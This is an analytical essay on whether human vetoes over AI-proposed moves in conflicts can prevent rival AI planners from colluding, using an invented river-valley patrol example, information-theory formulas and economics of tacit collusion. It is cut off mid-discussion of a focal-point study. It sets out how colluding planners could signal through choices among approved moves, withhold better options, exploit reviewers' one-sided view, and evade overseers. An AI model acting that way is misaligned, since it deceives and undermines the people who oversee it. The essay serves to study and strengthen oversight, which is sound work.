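# Can a human veto over AI-proposed moves stop rival AI systems from colluding?

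## How the arrangement works and what each reviewer can see

In human-in-the-loop control, an AI system proposes an action and a person has to approve it before anyone carries it out. Armed forces use it for planning and cyber operations, and guidance for companies recommends it for purchases and other commitments that are hard to undo. In a conflict, both sides may work this way at once, each with an AI system that proposes moves and a human reviewer who approves or rejects them. The reviewer can veto a move but may not be able to write a better one.

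The two AI systems might cooperate with each other at the expense of the people on both sides. A human veto may prevent this, since no proposed move goes ahead without a person's consent. How well it works depends on what the reviewer is trying to stop and how much of the exchange the reviewer can see.

The military version is well advanced. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes decision-support systems that turn sensor reports, intelligence, unit positions and supply data into suggestions for a particular user. An officer in charge of artillery and missiles, for example, gets a list of likely threats and of the friendly units best able to engage them. Ukraine and Israel have adopted such systems, China is experimenting with them, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for one, the Maven Smart System. Some newer tools offer a menu of proposed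 moves from which the reviewer picks one. COA-GPT, an experimental planner, generates options and helps leaders compare them (Army Research Laboratory, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026). According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, the Pentagon's Agent Network, which went live in June 2026, gives commanders options within seconds and leaves the selection of targets to people.

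The approval step may not be permanent everywhere. The head of US Army Cyber Command said that all of its AI agents' work currently has a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). A governance board there decides which agents may later do a task unsupervised.

Businesses do not yet have AI negotiating for both parties. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of Walmart, which uses software from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within fixed limits. The suppliers' negotiators are still human, and the report treats AI on both sides as a near-term extension. Very little research examines the full arrangement, with an AI system and a reviewer on each side of a conflict, so most of the evidence comes from related cases.

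### From proposal to reply

In a small invented example, two commanders face each other across a river valley, and each has an AI planner that proposes one patrol a night. The northern planner starts with information the south lacks: the northern troops' positions and fatigue, their scouts' reports, and when the next supply convoy is due. From this it works out four routes, along the ridge, down the road, through the orchard and by the river bank. All four serve the commander's purpose equally well at equal risk.

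The northern planner proposes sending a patrol to the orchard and gives its reasons (good cover, no patrol there since Monday). The northern commander finds nothing wrong and approves it, and the patrol goes out. Southern sensors detect it. The southern planner receives that observation along with the south's private information and proposes a patrol in response, which the southern commander approves or rejects. By the next evening, the northern planner's information includes where the southern patrol went.

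The northern commander would have approved any of the four routes. These routes are the approved set, meaning all the moves a reviewer would accept in a given situation, and the planner chose among them. If the planner had presented all four, the commander would have made the final choice, but the planner would still have drawn up the list.

In this loop, a human can veto a move only after the AI system proposes it and before its side executes it. The rival AI system then observes the executed move directly, with no person in between.

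### Why the channel stays open

If the two planners could send each other text, their owners could cut the connection, allow only fixed forms with no room for free wording, or have another program paraphrase each message before delivery. Reid and colleagues include the last two among their controls for interacting agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, discusses the similar idea of changing a text's phrasing while preserving its meaning, to break any code hidden in the phrasing. Restricting or rephrasing messages works only if their wording can change without changing what they are for.

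A patrol route has no wording that can be changed without changing the patrol. If someone replaces the orchard with the road, soldiers walk down the road. The southern planner is useless to its own commander unless it can respond to where the soldiers really are, so the content of the move must reach it intact. The same is true of a price that a competitor has to match or an offer that the other party has to accept or refuse.

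Armies hide movements when they can, and auctioneers can use sealed bids so that bidders don't see each other's offers while bidding. Such measures narrow the channel but can't close it while the conflict goes on, because each side keeps acting on whatever it learns about the other. A commander could also swap one route for another without losing anything if the two are equally good, which is about as close as anyone can get to rewording a move. But the commander would have to know the routes are equal and be willing to overrule a sensible proposal.

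People used this channel long before there were AI planners. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described tacit bargaining in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each aware that the other is doing the same. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) gives the idea a formal treatment. A controller's actions change the state of an environment and earn a reward, while a receiver sees only the states. The controller encodes a message in its sequence of actions, and the receiver decodes it from the sequence of states. The controller still does its task, but earns less reward. The more reward it must keep, the less it can communicate, and the paper works out this trade-off exactly. The paper's aim was to make the channel work, so its result shows that moves can carry messages, but not whether two separately built planners would ever settle on a shared code.

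### Collusion, with and without messages

Definitions of collusion vary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the usual human sense, a coordinated departure from rules or norms for gain at others' expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports three common elements: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a joint benefit at a victim's expense. Intention is hard to establish for software, and it may not mean much for simpler trading algorithms.

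For two AI systems in a conflict, collusion can be defined more narrowly as coordination that serves the systems' own ends against the interests of the people they act for. An "end" can be as simple as a score that a planner has learned to raise in training.

When sellers' pricing algorithms collude, Reid and colleagues point out, the sellers typically gain at consumers' expense, so a seller has little reason to look for collusion. In the valley, both commanders lose from collusion and so have a motive to look for it, which puts their vetoes in a better starting position than a seller's oversight of its own pricing software. The definition of collusion excludes cooperation that both sides would welcome. If the planners steer patrols apart and both commanders are glad of the lower casualties, that is not collusion, though a reviewer may struggle to tell the difference. Idowu and colleagues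 list this boundary among the field's open problems.

Tacit collusion is collusion that the parties reach by watching and answering each other's moves, with no message exchanged. The concept comes from economics, and Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, explain it with a short calculation. Two firms make the same product at the same cost. If both keep the price high, they share a profit of π in every period, so each gets π/2. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. A firm that keeps to the high price forever expects

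π/2 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (2(1 − δ)).

A firm that slightly undercuts its rival earns the whole π once, then nothing, because a price war follows. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as profitable when π / (2(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1/2. With n firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so three firms need a δ of at least 2/3 and larger groups need a higher one.

This calculation includes no communication between the firms. The high price holds because each firm expects the other to notice a cut and respond to it. Two rival AI systems meet several of the conditions that make this easy: there are only two of them, they interact repeatedly, each can observe at least part of what the other does, and no newcomer is likely to break up the arrangement. The figure of 1/2 does not carry over to patrols, because it depends on a cheat capturing an entire market for one period. But restraint is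 probably still worthwhile when future rounds matter enough and the other party can retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues also acknowledge that theory identifies which arrangements could last but is little help in predicting which, if any, will emerge in a given industry.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) hypothesizes that algorithms that learn to bid on behalf of power companies may tacitly collude without the companies intending it or knowing about it.

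Coordination can arise even without the watching. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two systems' decisions can line up because of a common cause, such as a shared base model. A system facing a near-copy of itself might also reason that its opponent will probably make the same choice, and hold back for that reason alone. Reid and colleagues expect organisations that deal with each other to use the same few commercial models. Two armies at war may be less likely to share a supplier, so this kind of coordination seems less likely in the valley than in a marketplace.

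### What a veto might be meant to stop

A commander who insists on approving every patrol could be worried about any of several dangers, and the valley case helps distinguish them.

One is a harmful outcome. The planner proposes a route across the north's own minefield, or one that leaves the supply depot without guards on the night the convoy arrives. The commander can catch this by checking a map and a timetable, whether the planner made a mistake or was helping the other side.

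Another is a hidden message, or signal, which is a feature of an executed move chosen to tell the other AI system something without the reviewers knowing. Suppose that, for both planners, the orchard stands for "the northern guns move tomorrow" and the other three routes stand for other things. The patrol through the orchard is a good one and the reasons given for it are true, but it also passes information to the enemy's planner. Because the four routes are equally likely and equally sensible, a single night's choice can distinguish four messages, or two bits of information. To stop this, the commander would need to know why the planner picked the orchard over three equally good routes.

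The last is coordination that needs no message. Suppose each planner's training rewards it for bringing patrols home unharmed. Southern patrols tend to stay away from the river bank on nights when northern patrols do, and a southern raid there follows a northern one. Over some weeks both planners stop proposing the bank. Losses fall and both planners score well, but nobody watches the one stretch of ground that both commanders wanted to contest. Each route came from the approved set, and the harm comes from the run of nights on which neither planner proposed the bank.

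These dangers can occur together or separately. A terrible route may be an honest error with no coordination behind it, and a code may carry only trivia. The abandoned river bank does serious harm even though each patrol was fine on its own. A veto could therefore work well against harmful moves and do nothing about the other two dangers, so "a human approves every move" is an incomplete assurance unless someone also says which of the three it covers.

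### Half of the exchange

Each commander has to make these judgements from one side of the valley. The northern commander's view looks like this:

| | Northern side | Southern side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information that goes into the planner | Visible | Hidden |
| Routes proposed, with the planner's reasons | Visible | Hidden |
| Routes the commander rejected | Visible | Hidden |
| Route the patrol took | Visible | Visible, as far as scouts and sensors reach |

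The southern commander is in the same position with the sides reversed. Reid and colleagues call the general problem cross-organisational opacity. Each organisation's logs and monitoring stay on its own side of the boundary, so it can see everything its own agents do and still miss a wider pattern in which they take part. Their subject is companies that share a marketplace or a contract. Enemies have far more reason to keep their records closed, so the problem should be worse in war.

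The northern commander's partial view is often enough to spot harmful outcomes, because that mostly requires knowing northern plans and northern ground. It helps much less with detecting a hidden message. When the northern planner sends one, the commander sees the route and the stated reasons but not what the southern planner did with its observation of the route. If the message comes from the southern planner, the northern commander sees a patrol on the road but not the alternatives it was chosen from.

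The river bank is even harder to interpret. The northern commander can see that northern patrols avoid it, for reasons that sound fair each time, and that southern patrols rarely appear there. The southern planner may never propose patrolling the bank, or it may propose it every night and a cautious southern commander refuses. The northern commander can't tell which is happening, and only the first would suggest that the planners are colluding.

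Like the reviewers, each planner sees only the other side's executed moves, not its proposals or reasons. The planners may still have an advantage if they share background knowledge that the reviewers lack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which language models tried to pass hidden messages in text past an overseer. GPT-4, the best performer, got messages through undetected 26% of the time, and success rates rose significantly when the communicating models had knowledge that the overseer did not. The experiment used written messages and models that are now several generations old, so the direction of the effect is more useful here than the percentage. The two commanders could offset their disadvantage most directly by comparing both sets of records, but each would then have to show the enemy its planner's logs.

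## What a veto blocks and what it leaves to the AI system that proposes

The best argument for the veto is that it doesn't require anyone to detect collusion. A commander can reject a harmful route without knowing why the planner proposed it. Suppose the commander correctly judges how much each possible move is worth to their side and rejects any move below a fixed minimum. Every executed move is then worth at least that minimum, so the side can lose at most the difference between the best available move and the minimum each time the AI systems collude on a move. A stricter commander reduces this possible loss by setting a higher minimum.

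The veto limits what the two planners can do for each other. Commanders are most likely to notice the biggest favours, such as leaving a convoy unguarded. The planners can still trade small favours that look sensible, such as keeping a patrol a little further from the enemy's guns than necessary, but they would need many of these to gain much. Vetoes also make each planner a less dependable partner. If the northern commander rejects a harmless route and keeps vetoing until the planner proposes a more aggressive one, the southern planner faces an attack when it had reason to expect restraint. It can't tell whether the commander used the veto or the northern planner broke the arrangement. Tacit collusion depends on each party interpreting the other's moves correctly, so frequent vetoes might be enough to end it.

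Approving moves is also easier than planning them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) argues from experience in research and development that checking a proposal is much easier than producing one in virtually every field. He was replying to *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people cannot check the plans of an AI system more capable than they are, because it searches options they never consider and its plans take effect through a world they only partly understand. Both were writing about AI far more capable than a patrol planner. For a route over familiar ground, Christiano's argument looks stronger.

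With a map and a few minutes, a commander can check that the orchard route is safe and useful. To check that it was the best route available, the commander would have to search through the alternatives, which is the work the planner was there to save. A colluding planner can therefore propose a safe, useful route every night and still serve the commander poorly by withholding better ones.

### The power to propose

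Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out what a proposer can do with this gap in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which models local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters accept or refuse it. If they refuse, a fallback takes effect, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. Nobody else can propose a budget. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter and assume that the official wants to get as large a budget as possible.

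Each voter compares only the proposal and the fallback, and votes yes if the proposal is at least as good. The setter therefore proposes the highest figure that at least half the voters will accept, which can be well above what most of them would have chosen. If a single reviewer replaces the electorate, the approved set is every move x for which u(x) ≥ u(q), where u(x) is the value of x to the reviewer and q is what happens without a move. The proposer can get any move in that set. A negotiator whose government must ratify any agreement has similar freedom.

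In the valley, suppose pressure on the rival runs from 0 to 10. The northern commander wants 8 and judges every other level by its distance from 8. If no move goes ahead, troops already in position keep the pressure at 2. The commander will therefore accept any proposal at least as close to 8 as 2 is, which means anything from 2 to 10. The northern planner is colluding, and its own score is highest at 3, where patrols look busy but do the enemy little harm. It proposes 3, and the commander approves because 3 is a slight improvement on 2.

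The veto ruled out 0 and 1, which would have meant pulling back. It guaranteed the commander only that the result would be no worse than doing nothing.

Romer and Rosenthal's main result concerns the fallback: the worse it is, the more the setter can get. They give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would usually recommend the same new bridge either way. They also warn that making a programme's budget fall to zero unless legislators renew it could strengthen the agency that runs the programme, because legislators will accept a lot to avoid zero. The commander's approved set changes in the same way:

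| Pressure if no move goes ahead | Approved set |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 |
| 5 | 5 to 10 |
| 7 | 7 to 9 |

A side can make its veto block more proposals without finding a better reviewer, by improving the plan that stays in force after a rejection. If the standing patrol plan has a pressure of 5, the commander will refuse the planner's proposal of 3.

In the referendum model, the law fixes the fallback that applies if a proposal is rejected, and the setter cannot change it. In a conflict, the fallback depends partly on the enemy. If a southern raid makes a night without a patrol more dangerous, the northern commander will be willing to approve more moves, and the southern commander has good reason to approve an effective raid. Two colluding planners could in principle use moves that look like honest fighting to widen the range of moves each other's commander will approve.

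The comparison is also limited because Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, no uncertainty, and a setter who knows what the voters want. Rosenthal (2012) later wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. By contrast, a commander who sees a new proposal every night can refuse a 3 in the hope of something better. If each unit of pressure up to 8 counts as one point, accepting 3 on two nights running gives 6 points. Refusing the first proposal gives 2 points that night and either 7 or 3 the next. If the chance of the 7 is p, the expected total is 5 + 4p, so refusing is at least as good as accepting when p is at least 1/4. With more nights ahead, a smaller chance would be enough.

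That calculation does not show whether the planner has any reason to improve its offer. A superintendent who loses the vote is stuck with a budget he or she dislikes, so the threat of a no vote gives the superintendent some reason to compromise. A planner that scores best at 3 loses little if the commander's refusal leaves the pressure at 2. If its training rewards it for bringing patrols home unharmed, it may score even better when no patrol goes out. A veto cannot bring about a move, so it is weakest where collusion consists of holding back, as it did between some enemy units in the First World War.

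### When the reviewer cannot see what was possible

The voters in the referendum model know that other budgets are possible, even though they can't put one on the ballot. A commander may not know that 7 was possible. On one night the enemy's guns cover every approach, and 3 is the most that a patrol can achieve. On another night a route worth 7 is open, but the planner leaves it out. The commander sees the same proposal both times, with reasons that are true both times, and approves it, so the planner doesn't need to lie about the route it proposes.

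A single proposal usually gives only a little evidence about the planner. Suppose an honest planner proposes 7 on half of all nights and 3 on the other half, when nothing better is available, while a colluding planner always proposes 3. If the commander initially puts the probability of collusion at 10%, seeing a 3 raises it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. Few commanders would discard a planner on that basis. A commander who refused every 3 would lose a point each time, unless the refusal produced a better proposal.

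Lupia (1992) modeled a version of agenda control closer to this situation, in which voters know more about the status quo than about the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. The model also includes credible endorsements, which suggest a partial remedy. A staff officer with the same maps and scouting reports could tell the commander whether 3 was the best of the options. The officer would have to redo part of the planner's work, so a side could probably do this only for important moves or a random sample.

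Asking the same planner for several routes doesn't achieve much. It can list routes worth 2, 2.5 and 3, and the commander will pick the one worth 3. The result is the same as with a single proposal, though the commander may be more confident in it.

### A second source of proposals

When an independent source adds a route worth 7 to the menu, the commander chooses it over 3, because 7 is 1 away from the ideal and 3 is 5 away. If the colluding planner wants the commander to choose its routes, it now has to offer something at least as good, between 7 and 9. Either way, the commander's shortfall drops from 5 to at most 1. The commander also learns from the extra proposal that more than 3 was possible, provided it can confirm that the route is real, which a colluding planner might well dispute.

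The second source doesn't have to be as good as the planner. If a staff officer can find only a route worth 5, the commander will still reject the planner's proposal worth 3, because the fallback is now worth 5 instead of 2. Romer and Rosenthal attributed the setter's power to the lack of competing proposals, but left open whether competition for the setter's position would remove that power or only reduce it.

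Drexler's open agency model (2023) extends this idea into a general design for using advanced AI. People set the goals. Several AI models propose plans, most of which are never carried out. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and further systems carry out limited tasks within a budget and a schedule. The design separates these roles but doesn't limit the models' ability, so a highly capable model could fill any of them.

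Drexler argued in 2022 that people could use even superintelligent systems in this way without the systems colluding. In his view, collusion gets harder as the participants become more numerous and varied, especially if a single defector can spoil it. It is also harder when they cannot communicate freely, and when each decision stands alone and gives the others little to observe. He claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems would prevent collusion, so describing one that would fail does not refute him.

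Two planners that watch each other every night do not fit his conditions well, and neither commander can do much about that. But the northern commander controls everything on the northern side, and could add proposers from different makers, start some of them each night with no memory of earlier exchanges, and reward a critic for finding a better route than the one proposed. If the competing proposals keep beating the northern planner's, the southern planner gains little from an arrangement with it.

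It also matters how the extra proposers go wrong. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that a user can do well with several AI advisers even if every adviser has the wrong aims. They require some weighted mix of the advisers' aims to come close to the user's own:

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε for every action a and state of the world y.

Here u is the user's utility, each Uᵢ is one adviser's utility, the weights wᵢ are not negative, c is a constant, and ε is the permitted error. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who consults several AI systems, each biased towards one company's drugs. If every relevant company has a system in the market, the biases cancel out in the average.

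The condition can be met on the pressure scale, where the commander's ideal is 8. If one planner penalises a move by its squared distance from 3 and another by its squared distance from 10, weights of 2/7 and 5/7 give a mix that is best at 2/7 × 3 + 5/7 × 10 = 8. Apart from a constant, this mix equals the squared distance from 8, so the condition holds exactly. If the planners favour 3 and 4 instead, every mix is best somewhere between 3 and 4, so no choice of weights meets the condition. A commander with a timid planner should therefore gain more from adding an overly aggressive one than from adding a second timid one. Even if the commander could choose only between 3 and 10, they would take 10, which is 2 away from the ideal, while 3 is 5 away.

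Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable mixes exist in practice. They made up to 100 AI personas by rewording one prompt and had them judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mix of personas matched the original prompt's judgements substantially better than any single persona did. This result is encouraging, but the errors of reworded prompts may vary more in direction than those of planners trained towards the same score.

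The advisers in this theory give the user information, and the user can then choose any action, so the user has more freedom than a reviewer with only a veto. The proofs also concern a Nash equilibrium, in which no adviser can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, so they do not rule out two advisers doing better by changing together.

### When the second proposer colludes too

Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally end up cooperating with each other and not with humanity. He says people could not take part in this cooperation because they cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems.

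His example involves two AI systems, one that designs nanotechnology and one that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can still commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains by approving the design. A person in the checker's place could not verify the commitment, and so could not rely on it. The equivalent in the valley would be for the source of the 7 to hold it back and let the 3 win, in return for a share of whatever the planners gain.

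Yudkowsky limits the claim to systems that can reason about each other's code, or about what that code is likely to be. Drexler's argument also covers superintelligent systems, so the two disagree about whether different roles, goals and information would still prevent collusion once such systems could make and verify promises. Both rely on general reasoning, not experiments. Drexler's conditions seem the better guide for planners that rival armies build separately and keep secret, because promises between them would be hard to verify. Yudkowsky's argument would be much harder to dismiss if the systems were far more capable and there were only two proposers.

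Any bargain must also benefit both parties. If the second proposer's score rises only with pressure on the enemy, proposing a 3 lowers its score, and the first planner would have to make up the loss in some other way. If both proposers score well by bringing patrols home unharmed, each will favour quiet routes without any bargain, and the commander will get two proposals of 3 that look independent.

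Adding proposers helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose there are three, each with a 30% chance of going along with the collusion. If those chances are independent, all three do so 2.7% of the time. If all three run on the same base model and fail together, the chance stays at 30%, and the commander may trust the menu of proposed moves more because three sources agree.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic because humans cannot verify an AI system's promises, but this also seems to make a human proposer useful, since people cannot be tempted by a promise they cannot verify. If a staff officer drafts a route before seeing the planners' routes, the commander has a fallback that the planners have little power to influence. However, the officer will miss routes that a planner would find, and can draft only a limited number in a night.

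This kind of competition pushes the planner towards better moves, but if the planner must offer a route worth 7 to be chosen, it may still have several such routes to pick from.

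## How a choice among approved moves still carries information

In the valley, two planners that attach the same meanings to the four routes can pass two bits a night. Approval does not remove the signal, because all four routes pass the northern commander's check and the commander approves whichever one the planner uses to send its message.

If a reviewer would approve any of k moves and the AI system can choose among them, its choice can convey one of k messages, which is log₂(k) bits. Two routes give 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. Telling the other planner either "hold back" or "press on" takes 1 bit, so two acceptable routes are enough. Sending a position on a grid of 1,024 squares takes 10 bits, or five nights with a choice of four acceptable routes each night.

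Stricter review removes information slowly, because each halving of the approved set removes only one bit. A commander who cuts 64 acceptable routes to 8 has ruled out seven-eighths of the options, but the planner's pick can still carry 3 of the original 6 bits. To remove all the information, the commander would have to approve only one route, leaving the planner no choice.

The figure log₂(k) is a maximum, which the planner reaches by using all k moves equally often. The general measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂(p), where p is the probability of each move. If the planner uses one route on 85% of nights and each of the other three on 5%, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. Some of that variation may have nothing to do with a message. The information that actually gets through is the mutual information,

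I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where X is the message, Y is the executed move, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the move that remains for someone who knows the message. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate mutual information with umbrellas. An umbrella reveals tomorrow's forecast if its owner always checks a reliable one, reveals less if the owner just looks at the clouds, and reveals nothing if the owner doesn't mind getting wet. Capacity is the highest mutual information that a sender can achieve with a given set of moves.

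### Two older versions of the problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an earlier version of this problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode some of the data in it. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more drastic measures. His solution was for the customer to determine the bill, while the program could still refuse the job. In the valley, the commander would have to write the route and the planner could only object, which would give up most of the benefit of having a planner. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson also suggested the less drastic option of limiting how much information can leak.

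*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes two parties who exchange encrypted messages through a reviewer, called the host. The host decrypts each message and checks that it says exactly what everyone agreed it should say. If two different encrypted versions decrypt to the same approved message, the sender can convey one extra bit by choosing between them, even though the host is right that the message itself hides nothing.

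The idea came out of arms control. In *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), he traces it to a 1978 American plan that would have let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The earliest hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits. Two bits about a missile's location would narrow 1,000 silos to 250, and ten would be enough to identify the silo. (The United States never used the scheme, and ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) mentions a reader's doubts about parts of the background story.)

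Simmons's host would lose nothing by insisting on a single encrypted version of each message, but a commander who insists on a single route can no longer use the others.

### Vetoes as noise

A commander who sometimes rejects acceptable routes disrupts the messages, and how much depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the commander rejects a proposal with probability v, for reasons unrelated to the message, and no patrol goes out. The southern planner sees that there was no patrol and knows that it has missed a message. The capacity is then

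(1 − v) log₂(k).

With four routes and a 10% rejection rate, the capacity is 1.8 bits a night. The northern planner can reach it just by proposing the same route again after each rejection, so each 2-bit message takes about 1.1 nights on average. To cut the capacity to 1 bit a night, half of what it would be with no rejections, the commander would have to reject half of all proposals. If the planner is honest, nearly all of those rejected proposals would be good ones.

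Replacing the route without the southern planner noticing does more damage. Suppose that with probability e the commander sends the patrol along one of the other routes, chosen at random. The southern planner sees an ordinary patrol and can't tell whether it is on the proposed route. The capacity falls to

log₂(k) − H(e) − e log₂(k − 1),

where H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The H(e) term reflects the doubt about whether a replacement happened. The last term reflects the doubt about which of the other k − 1 routes the planner had proposed.

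| What the commander does, with four acceptable routes | Capacity in bits per night |
| --- | --- |
| Approves every proposal | 2 |
| Rejects 10%, and no patrol goes out | 1.8 |
| Rejects 30%, and no patrol goes out | 1.4 |
| Replaces 10% with another route | 1.37 |
| Replaces 30% with another route | 0.64 |
| Replaces 75% with another route | 0 |

At a rate of 10%, unnoticed replacement removes about three times as much information as visible rejection. At 75%, the patrol is equally likely to take each of the four routes whatever the northern planner proposed, so the southern planner learns nothing from the route. Above 75%, the route carries some information again. If the commander replaces every proposal, about 0.4 bits still get through, because the southern planner learns one route that the northern planner did not propose.

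For this kind of replacement, the commander needs a list of other acceptable routes and the authority to order one. A veto alone isn't enough, because if the commander rejects the orchard route and asks the planner to try again, the planner picks the next route too.

These capacities also describe long runs of moves. With a 10% replacement rate, the southern planner misreads one night in ten if it takes each route at face value, so the planners would have to spread a message over several nights to make it reliable. They can still communicate despite the noise. Lampson pointed out that a program can leak data through even a tiny effect on a computer's performance, although perhaps very slowly. When Sokota and colleagues added random disturbances to a sender's actions, communication got worse only gradually.

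Still, noise may hurt collusion more than the capacity figures suggest, because an unexpected raid can end it before the planners have had enough quiet nights to repeat their messages.

Both formulas assume that the commander's interventions don't depend on which route the planner proposes. If the commander always refuses the ridge, the planner will stop using it and send 1.58 bits through the other three routes without noise. The planner could also use rejection as a signal. By proposing something the commander is certain to refuse, it can ensure that no patrol goes out that night, which gives it a fifth option.

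### When some options are better than others

The four routes in the example are equally good, so the planner can signal without giving up any quality. With unequal routes, it has to give up some. Sokota and colleagues give a small example in which a sender has one of two messages and can take an action worth 4, 3 or 0 points. A receiver sees the action and guesses the message, and a correct guess earns ζ points. If the sender always takes the best action, the receiver learns nothing from it and the average total is 4 + ζ/2. If the sender takes the 4 for one message and the 3 for the other, the average is 3.5 + ζ. The sender gives up half a point on average to send one bit, which is worthwhile when ζ is more than 1.

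A commander whose minimum is 3 would approve both of those actions. Raising the minimum to 4 would end the signalling, but only if the commander could tell a 3 from a 4.

The planner can also give up fewer points. If it takes the 3 on only one night in ten, it loses an average of 0.1 points a night, and its choices have an entropy of 0.47 bits. That is almost half the information for a fifth of the lost points. A side that checks for collusion by looking for a drop in its planner's results could therefore miss quite a lot of communication.

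In larger tests, Sokota and colleagues sent images through the moves of a player in two simple computer games, Pong and a pole-balancing task. The receiver recovered the images without error, and the player still scored at or near the maximum. A player often has several good moves, and the choice among them was enough to carry an image. However, the sender and receiver started with a shared scheme for encoding and decoding the images.

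A deliberately bad move can improve a team's overall score by giving a partner useful information. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, discuss a game that Gossner and others solved in 2003. Two partners repeatedly guess a coin flip and score a point only when both are right. One of them knows the whole sequence of flips in advance, but they can communicate only through their guesses. If the informed partner always guessed correctly, the other would be right half the time and the average score would be 0.5. They can reach the best possible average, 0.82, if the informed partner sometimes guesses wrong on purpose to signal later flips to the other.

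Cuff and Zhao prove a general condition for games of this kind,

H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B).

Here X is the flip, A is the informed partner's guess and B is the other partner's guess. The left side is the freedom that remains in A once X and B are known, and the right side is how much B reflects the flip. The uninformed partner can therefore learn no more about the flip than the informed partner's remaining freedom can convey. A colluding planner could signal with mediocre patrols as the informed partner does with wrong guesses, and a commander who judged each night separately would see only an occasional disappointing route. However, the partners in the game can agree on a strategy before it starts, which rival planners may never be able to do.

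### Timing and other small choices

Planning a patrol involves more than choosing a route. If the patrol can leave at any of four equally suitable hours, there are 16 combinations of route and hour, and the planner can send 4 bits instead of 2. A choice between two patrol sizes adds another bit. The commander may not think to review the hour.

Cuff and Zhao raise the same possibility for high-speed trading. They ask how much two trading systems could communicate through the timing of their trades, without hurting their profits, if they wanted to shift market prices together. They don't work out an answer for real markets.

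Someone other than the planner can take over these smaller choices. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, did something similar for games such as poker played over a network. Secure protocols normally use random numbers, and a cheating player can hide messages in them. Lepinski and colleagues fix the randomness before play begins, so that each permitted action corresponds to exactly one acceptable network message. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game. This removes the extra channel that the protocol would have created. Players can still communicate through their choice of action, which Lepinski and colleagues call game-intrinsic communication and say their method should not prevent. The method also does not block physical signals, such as coughs, or signals sent through the exact timing of messages.

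Some spectrum auctions limit bidders to a menu of amounts. Patrol plans could be limited in a similar way, with a standard form that fixes the patrol's size and departure time and offers a short list of named routes. If the list has k routes, the planner can convey at most log₂(k) bits by choosing one. A fixed departure time would help the enemy plan an ambush, so the commander would do better to set the hour by throwing dice.

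Such controls can have serious drawbacks where speed matters. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that closing a computer's timing channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Waiting until a set hour would do little harm to a patrol but much more to a fast trading system.

### How rival planners could come to share a meaning

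Capacity is only an upper limit on what a choice of route can communicate. If the southern planner doesn't know what the orchard stands for, it learns nothing useful from a patrol there. Four messages can be matched to four routes in 24 ways, so two planners that each chose a code at random would agree completely one time in 24. A code for "hold back" and "press on" is much easier to share, because two messages can be matched to two routes in only two ways, and a quiet route is a more natural choice for "hold back" than an aggressive one.

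Schelling called a choice that stands out to everyone involved a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time. People do much better because many pick 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 language models with people on questions of this kind. The human answers came from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with about 50 participants and 14 questions in each city. The models answered every question 90 times, with the options in different orders. The main measure was the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer, adjusted for the number of options. The models often matched or beat people, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham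 questions when the task was to coordinate. The models had trouble with numerical common sense and with options that stand out for cultural reasons.

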